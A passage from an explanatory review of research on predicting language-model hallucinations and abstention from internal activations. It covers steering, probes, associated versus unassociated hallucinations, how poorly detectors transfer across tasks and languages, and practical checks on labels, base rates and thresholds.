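*Entity-Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports a similar experiment on a base model, which hasn't had the training that turns a model into an assistant. Boosting 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. But those features probably include some for basketball itself, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of recognizing the name. Removing all 4,697 from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, and removing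 the same number of random features lowered it by 29. The base model also didn't decline to answer by default.

Even models trained as assistants differ in whether they answer or decline by default. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, including obscure ones about events before its training cutoff. The model declined 147 questions, all about events after the cutoff, and gave 156 wrong answers about earlier events. Nearly all the questions about later events mention a year, so recent dates, rather than a lack of knowledge, seem to make the model decline. Kazei found features associated with declining but none that marked wrong answers in general, and concluded that this model answers by default.

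Steering Qwen3-1.7B also showed that a reply can open like a refusal and still answer the question. Kazei pushed the activations towards refusal on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the push was 0.9 times the activations' normal length, 97% of the replies opened with a typical refusal word such as "As", the start of a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff. Only 30% of the replies were refusals, and most of the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same word, without changing its activations, produced about the same share of refusals.

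Steering the model strongly away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of originally correct answers stayed correct. The steering direction seems to control how a reply begins, not whether the model has the fact.

### Models that have the signal and still answer

Other researchers have measured how often models answer despite internal signs that they shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of the reply, they compared the model's scores for two groups of tokens, those that usually begin an abstention and all the others:

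Δ = (highest score among answering tokens) − (highest score among abstaining tokens)

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUC of 0.811, so the models distinguished them. But Δ was still zero or higher on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

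Because each part of a layer adds its output to the residual stream, the researchers could estimate how much each part contributed to Δ. Typically, about 5% of the parts mattered most. The parts that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier using these parts' activations made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of Δ. The activations therefore contain information about answerability that the model's decision doesn't fully reflect.

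That information isn't necessarily about the model's knowledge. Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary facts. A model can detect that a passage lacks a fact without tracking what it learned in training.

On 3,369 questions from the SelfAware benchmark, a linear probe at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions it answered were slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the difference-of-means axis than those it declined. The model appears to have a clear internal signal that a question is unanswerable, but not to use it to abstain.

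But the model also abstained on 27% of the answerable questions. Many of these are trivia that an 8-billion-parameter model might not know, so declining them can be sensible. Some of the unanswerable questions are hypothetical or subjective, and a model can answer those thoughtfully without hallucinating. The answerable and unanswerable questions also differ in wording, and without a text-only baseline it's unclear how much the probe learned beyond that. A probe for questions that have no answer could point in a quite different direction from a probe for questions whose answer the model doesn't know.

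Other evidence suggests that models act on an internal signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that steering a model's confidence changed how often it abstained. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the total effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. These results support a role for the model's confidence in its answer, which can be high for a false belief and low for a fact the model has read many times. A model may also be unable to describe a signal that a probe can detect. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, found that models could learn to report their activations along only some directions.

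### What training to abstain changes

The base model in the Batkin experiment guessed a sport, as a system trained to continue text would. Abstention mostly comes from later training, but Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning adapted an existing mechanism for recognising entities. They found their features with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, and the same features changed refusals in the chat version.

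The type of later training seems to matter a lot. According to Kazei, Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, generated refusals for them and trained on those refusals. Of the questions about events after the cutoff that Llama 3.2 3B didn't answer correctly, it declined 97.5%. Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third of the ones it didn't answer correctly. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, Llama declined 62.9% and Qwen 1.7%.

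Kazei considers this training the most plausible explanation for the difference, and found no equivalent stage in the published reports for Qwen3 or Gemma. But Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report as saying that its training data included examples encouraging refusals, so Llama and Gemma may differ in the method or amount of this training. Kazei also found a stronger internal signal of correctness in Llama. Model size probably doesn't explain this, because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was close to the smaller Qwen on that measure, but Llama and Qwen also differ in their original training data and architecture. A cleaner test would train two copies of one base model, only one of them with examples of abstention, then repeat the installation and removal tests on both. If abstention training strengthens the link between the signal and the decision, the copy that received it should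 score higher on both tests, even if a probe separates known from unknown entities equally well in the two copies.

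## Whether separation predicts hallucination

Even a perfect detector of unseen inputs would miss many hallucinations, because models also make mistakes about material they trained on. In a hypothetical example, users send a model 1,000 queries, of which 200 are unseen. The model hallucinates on 70% of the unseen queries and 15% of the seen ones, for a total of 140 + 120 = 260 hallucinations. A detector that flags exactly the 200 unseen queries catches 140 of the 260, or 54%. Its precision, the share of flagged queries that lead to a hallucination, is 70%.

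Now suppose the detector is only 80% accurate on each group, about what Ji and colleagues reported for news headlines, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. It flags 160 unseen queries, 112 of which lead to hallucinations, and 160 seen queries, 24 of which do. The last column of the table gives the AUC for predicting hallucinations from the flag alone.

| Detector | Queries flagged | Hallucinations caught | Precision | AUC |
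|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect at detecting unseen queries | 200 | 140 (54%) | 70% | 0.73 |
| 80% accurate on each group | 320 | 136 (52%) | 42.5% | 0.64 |
| Flags queries at random | 320 | 83 (32%) | 26% | 0.50 |

The less accurate detector catches almost as many hallucinations but raises far more false alarms. Its precision is 42.5%, still well above the 26% of all queries that lead to a hallucination.

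Errors on seen material set a ceiling on what exposure alone can reveal. If a share u of queries is unseen, and the model hallucinates at rates hᵤ on unseen queries and hₛ on seen ones, a perfect exposure detector catches

u·hᵤ / (u·hᵤ + (1 − u)·hₛ)

of all hallucinations. With the same error rates but only 5% of queries unseen, this falls to 20%. The detector could catch more only by flagging seen queries as well, and only 15% of those flags would be right.

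The assumption that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated may be too pessimistic. A detector might classify texts the model only partly remembers as unseen, and the model probably makes more errors on those texts. But such a detector would be predicting errors partly by measuring recall, and researchers can train a probe to predict errors directly, without first estimating whether the model has seen the input.

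### Predicting errors directly

Ji and colleagues took this direct route in their second experiment. They point out that hallucinations can come from both seen and unseen data, and that outsiders can rarely sort queries into the two groups. They therefore had Llama-2-7B respond to queries from over 700 datasets, covering 15 types of task such as question answering, summarisation and translation. They trained a classifier on the activation at the last token of each query, before the model had written anything, to predict which responses would be hallucinations.

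Ji and colleagues labeled the responses using three automatic measures. Rouge-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the response in the same order. The second measure tests whether the response follows logically from the reference or context, and QuestEval uses generated questions to check whether the response is faithful to its source. They counted a response as faithful if it passed the logical test and scored above the median on the other two measures, and as a hallucination if it failed the logical test and scored below both medians. They dropped the mixed cases.

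The classifier's accuracy averaged 84.32%, with 74.22% on dialogue, 76.90% on translation and 96.00% on number conversion. Asking Llama-2 whether it could answer a query accurately was of little use, because it nearly always answered yes. Another baseline used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the query's tokens are to the model, as a stand-in for whether the query was in the training data. This baseline's accuracy was 92.08% for turning data into text but only 50.36% for translation. Familiarity with the query therefore predicted errors much less reliably than a classifier trained on errors.

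These accuracies probably overstate how well the classifier would do in practice. Dropping the mixed cases removes the responses hardest to judge, and no human checked the labels. The labels also penalise valid responses that differ from the reference. Title generation had the highest hallucination rate. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a single standard answer, so many of the titles labelled as hallucinations may have been good ones.

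It's also unclear how much of the signal concerns Llama-2's own knowledge. When Ji and colleagues predicted Llama-2's errors from the activations of a different model, Mistral-7B, accuracy fell only from 82.55% to 81.00% on question answering and from 88.95% to 85.42% on summarisation. Since Mistral's activations can't show what Llama-2 in particular failed to learn, most of the signal must come from the query itself, such as its difficulty, or from gaps in knowledge that the two models share.

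The classifier transferred poorly to other tasks. After training on translation, it had an F1 score of 20.45% and an accuracy of 37.50% on question answering, so reversing every prediction would have been more accurate. Training on question answering and testing on translation gave an accuracy of 65.10%. Even on question-answering datasets that it hadn't trained on, accuracy was 73.32%, about nine points lower than on those it had. It did better on ANAH, a separate set of annotated hallucinations in question answering, with an accuracy of 78.83%.

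### False answers about familiar people

Errors are hard to detect partly because a model can produce a false answer in much the same way as a true one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that wrongly gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because "Obama" and "Chicago" appear together so often that it has learned a strong association between them. The paper calls this an associated hallucination. If a model has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston and wrongly gives Portland as her birthplace, the error is an unassociated hallucination.

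To study the two kinds separately, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata, in 12,293 prompts. They then blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Here p and q are the probabilities of a token before and after blocking the name, m is their average, and the sums run over all tokens. The divergence is zero if blocking doesn't change the probabilities. A false answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

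In Llama's activations, the associated hallucinations overlapped with correct answers, while the unassociated ones formed a separate group. The paper's t-SNE plot shows this, as does the silhouette coefficient, computed on the activations themselves. The coefficient is near 0 when two groups overlap and approaches 1 when they are compact and far apart. It was 0.397 between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, and 0.002 between correct answers and associated ones.

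Cheang and colleagues then tested several detectors on each kind of hallucination. They trained most of these on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives each detector's AUC for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
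| Activations at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Page views are a crude measure of exposure, because people with popular Wikipedia pages probably appear more often in training data. They don't involve the model at all, but they predicted unassociated hallucinations with an AUC of 0.87, close to the best probe's 0.93. Much of what the probes detect could therefore be how familiar the name is, like the entity features Ferrando and colleagues found. For associated hallucinations, page views were no better than guessing.

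Associated hallucinations are also more common for popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. For roughly the least popular third of subjects, 1% of Llama's answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. For the most popular group, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones. So nearly a third of the errors about the most popular subjects were of the kind that probes detect poorly.

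Part of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They selected associated hallucinations for their strong dependence on the name, which correct answers share, so a detector that measures this dependence was bound to separate the two poorly. They acknowledge this for attention. But corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token also affected associated hallucinations and correct answers similarly, which the definition doesn't guarantee. An AUC of 0.69 is still clearly above chance, so the probe detected some difference between associated hallucinations and correct answers. The study covers only short factual completions about people.

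The same overlap limited attempts to teach the models to decline. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. When the training used associated hallucinations instead, the model still declined only 33% of the new questions that had led to associated ones.

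Applying these refusal rates to 1,000 questions about the most popular people shows what they could mean for users. Before fine-tuning, the model gives 520 correct answers and 480 false ones. Afterwards it declines about 471 questions, including 153 it would have answered correctly, and still gives about 162 false answers. The error rate among the questions it answers falls from 48% to 31%, but 101 of the remaining errors are associated hallucinations, which are hard to detect. These figures are only illustrative because the refusal rates come from people of varying popularity.

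### New tasks, datasets and languages

Many detectors are meant for a different setting, in which a model answers from documents in the prompt. RAGTruth contains 17,790 such responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. The responses come from three tasks: question answering, summarising news, and describing businesses from structured data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) found that a detector can do well on RAGTruth just by recognising which task a response comes from.

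They examined ReDeEP, a leading method that compares how much a model draws on the supplied documents with how much it draws on what it learned in training. On Llama-2-7B's responses, ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.732 across all of RAGTruth. But Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, far more often than in the other two tasks. A rule that labelled every business description a hallucination and every other response faithful had an AUC of 0.712. The table shows the results within each task.

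| Task | Hallucination rate | ReDeEP AUC | Logistic regression probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 86% | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| Summaries | 46% | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| All three together | | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Both methods did better on the combined data than on any single task. In the combined data, a hallucinated response and a faithful one often come from different tasks, so a detector that only recognises the task can rank many such pairs correctly. The business prompts are easy to recognise because they contain data in a distinctive format, and a linear probe on Llama's activations identified them perfectly.

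Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The logistic regression probe had an AUC of 0.514 and ReDeEP had 0.516, both close to chance. Probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Some of the drop on SQuAD could come from the labels, because human annotators labelled RAGTruth while another language model judged the SQuAD answers, but that can't explain the failures between RAGTruth tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues suggest studying narrower kinds of hallucination instead of treating them all as one, and they don't conclude that transfer is impossible.

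*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a more recent and more encouraging result on RAGTruth. A separate "observer" model processes the response, and a linear probe on the observer's activations predicts whether the response is a hallucination. The AUC was 0.894 on the combined data and 0.859 when averaged over the tasks, so differences in hallucination rates between tasks inflated the combined figure only slightly. The method also works for closed models because it doesn't need activations from the model that wrote the response. For the same reason, its success provides little evidence about whether a model can detect its own errors.

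Changing the language can also make a detector fail, depending on the model. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models that can answer in both English and Arabic. It used TruthfulQA in English, an Arabic translation of the same 772 questions, and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. The detector used token probabilities and measures of how activations and attention changed between layers, rather than raw activations. The first two AUC columns are for training and testing on the same version of TruthfulQA, and the others are for transfer.

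| Model | English | Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to HalluScore | HalluScore to Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.545 | 0.444 |
| Silma | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.657 | 0.744 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.718 | 0.701 |
| Ministral | 0.715 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.705 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 0.703 |
| Aya | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.865 | 0.720 |

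For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English worked as well on Arabic as one trained on Arabic, but for Silma it did worse than guessing. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on a balanced mix of languages represent English and Arabic more similarly than Arabic-focused models such as Silma and Allam do. The study covered only six models, so this explanation is plausible but not established, and a user couldn't safely rely on it to predict whether a particular detector would transfer.

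The highest AUC, 0.865 for Aya on HalluScore, is uncertain because it probably depends on only about 12 truthful answers, which would give it a standard error of about 0.04. When Alansari and colleagues trained and tested on HalluScore, Aya's F1 score was 97.00% in every run, exactly what a classifier would get by labelling every answer a hallucination if 194 of the 206 test answers were hallucinated. Rescaling the English and Arabic measurements separately also helped the transfer between languages. A new user would need a batch of unlabelled answers in the new language to do the same.

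### What the detectors do well

Detectors can be very accurate on data like their training data. For example, the logistic regression probes of Lee and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.952. In their study, factual and hallucinated answers differed mainly by a shift along one direction, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval questions and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA.

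But many of these strong results come from activations computed after the model has processed an answer, often one supplied by the dataset. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) gave Llama-2 models the same question followed by either a correct or a false answer. The final activation usually differed more from the activation at the end of the question when the answer was correct. This shows that the models process correct and false answers differently, but the measurement can't be used to predict a hallucination before an answer exists.

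Supplied answers can also make a comparison between methods unfair. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports AUCs of 0.425 to 0.541 for methods that check whether a model's sampled answers agree. HaluEval supplies a correct and a false answer to each question. If the labels refer to those answers, sampling the model's own answers can't reveal which supplied answer the probe received, so these methods should score near chance.

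Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Token Probes* by labelling answers that the models had written themselves. Their detector, ACT-ViT, is a small network adapted from image recognition. It treats the activations for a whole answer like an image, with layers and tokens in place of rows and columns of pixels. Across 15 combinations of three models and five datasets, it beat the best earlier method in 14. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, its AUC was 0.910, compared with 0.871 for the best linear probe and 0.697 for the best simple score based on output probabilities.

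ACT-ViT also transferred. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on 14 combinations of dataset and model and tested it on the remaining one. It beat the best probability score in 13 of 15 cases, and its AUC was 37 points higher on film reviews with Mistral-7B. This is much better than the near-chance transfer that Dubanowska and colleagues found, but the test was also easier. When film reviews with Mistral were left out, for example, the training data still included film reviews with the other two models and other datasets with Mistral. Leaving out a dataset for all three models at once would be a stricter test.

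To work on a model it had not been trained on, ACT-ViT needed labelled answers from that model to train a small adapter, while the rest of the detector stayed fixed. It then beat both the linear probes and the probability scores in 13 of 15 cases. Reusing the detector can save a lot of labelling. With Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, ACT-ViT with an adapter fine-tuned on about 1,000 labelled answers beat a linear probe trained on all 10,000.

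All these methods run quickly. Ji and colleagues' classifier took 0.05 seconds per query, compared with 3.37 seconds to generate up to 50 tokens. ACT-ViT takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second once the activations are available, but it needs the finished answer, so it can't save the time spent generating one. Collecting labelled answers takes more effort than running the methods.

### Checks before relying on a score

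**Labels.** A detector learns whatever its labels measure, so a user should first decide what counts as a hallucination and then check a sample of labels by hand. Automatic measures can fail outside the setting they were designed for. For example, Alansari and colleagues replaced a common similarity measure with a language model judge because the measure works poorly on Arabic and can't reliably identify valid paraphrases. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for measuring models' uncertainty, reports that many papers don't clearly state how they judge correctness, and that they compare results based on different criteria.

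The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common hallucinations are. Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of true and false answers, but real traffic is rarely so balanced. Cheang and colleagues report a detector that, at one threshold, caught 86.7% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. With those rates, 92% of its flags are correct if half of all answers are hallucinations, but only 38% are if hallucinations make up 5% of answers. For associated hallucinations, the corresponding detector caught 60.1% and wrongly flagged 32.1% of correct answers, so at a 5% base rate only 9% of its flags would be correct.

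**Threshold.** A probability from a detector trained on balanced data also needs adjusting before anyone uses it to make decisions. If the true base rate is b and hallucinations and correct answers otherwise look the same as in training,

adjusted odds = (detector's odds) × b / (1 − b)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 5%, the adjusted odds are 9 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.47, a probability of only 32%. Whether the user should check the answer depends on the loss M from a missed hallucination and the loss C from an unnecessary check. Checking is worthwhile when the probability that the answer is false is above C/(C + M). The user should therefore check this answer if C is a ninth of M, which puts the threshold at 10%, but not if the two losses are equal, which puts it at 50%.

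A hallucination detector should be tested on data from the same model, task and language as the real queries, with results reported separately for each task. Comparing it with a simple rule based on task type or answer length will show whether it has learned anything more. The test should also use many different prompts, because generating more answers to the same prompts doesn't show whether a result depends on which prompts were chosen. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt designed to induce different hallucinations in GPT-2. With 15 prompts of each kind, one measure differed significantly between the kinds in 90% of 20 repeated runs. With 30 prompts of each kind, it did so in only 5%.

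*PARALLAX* (2026) studies whether detectors exploit the way researchers build benchmarks. It fixed the same four relative layer depths in advance for all twelve models, to avoid choosing layers on the test data. A detector may also need refitting after a seemingly minor change. For example, each probe in *Grounding Probes* is tied to one observer model, one layer and one numerical precision.

**Comparison with the model's outputs.** Activations are worth using only if they add information that simpler or more easily obtained signals lack. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether answers were correct, starting with the meanings of 20 sampled answers and then adding token probabilities and activations. The table gives the AUCs for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

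| Questions | Model | Sampled answers | With token probabilities | With activations too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| PopQA | Qwen | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 |
| PopQA | Llama | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| MMLU | Qwen | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 |
| MMLU | Llama | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 |

Adding activations helped most for Qwen on PopQA, where the AUC rose by 0.036, and made almost no difference on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. These figures don't measure how well activations would do alone. Sampling 20 answers for every query takes much more computation than a probe, which needs only one pass through the model but requires labelled training data. The operator of a service with heavy traffic and a stable task could reasonably choose the probe even if it were only as accurate as sampling.

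The comparison should include a separate test on answers the model gave with high confidence, because users are least likely to notice errors in those answers. Liang and colleagues found that every signal predicted errors less well as the model's confidence rose. Adding activations to the output probabilities helped most on these confident errors, so an average over all answers can understate the value of activations.
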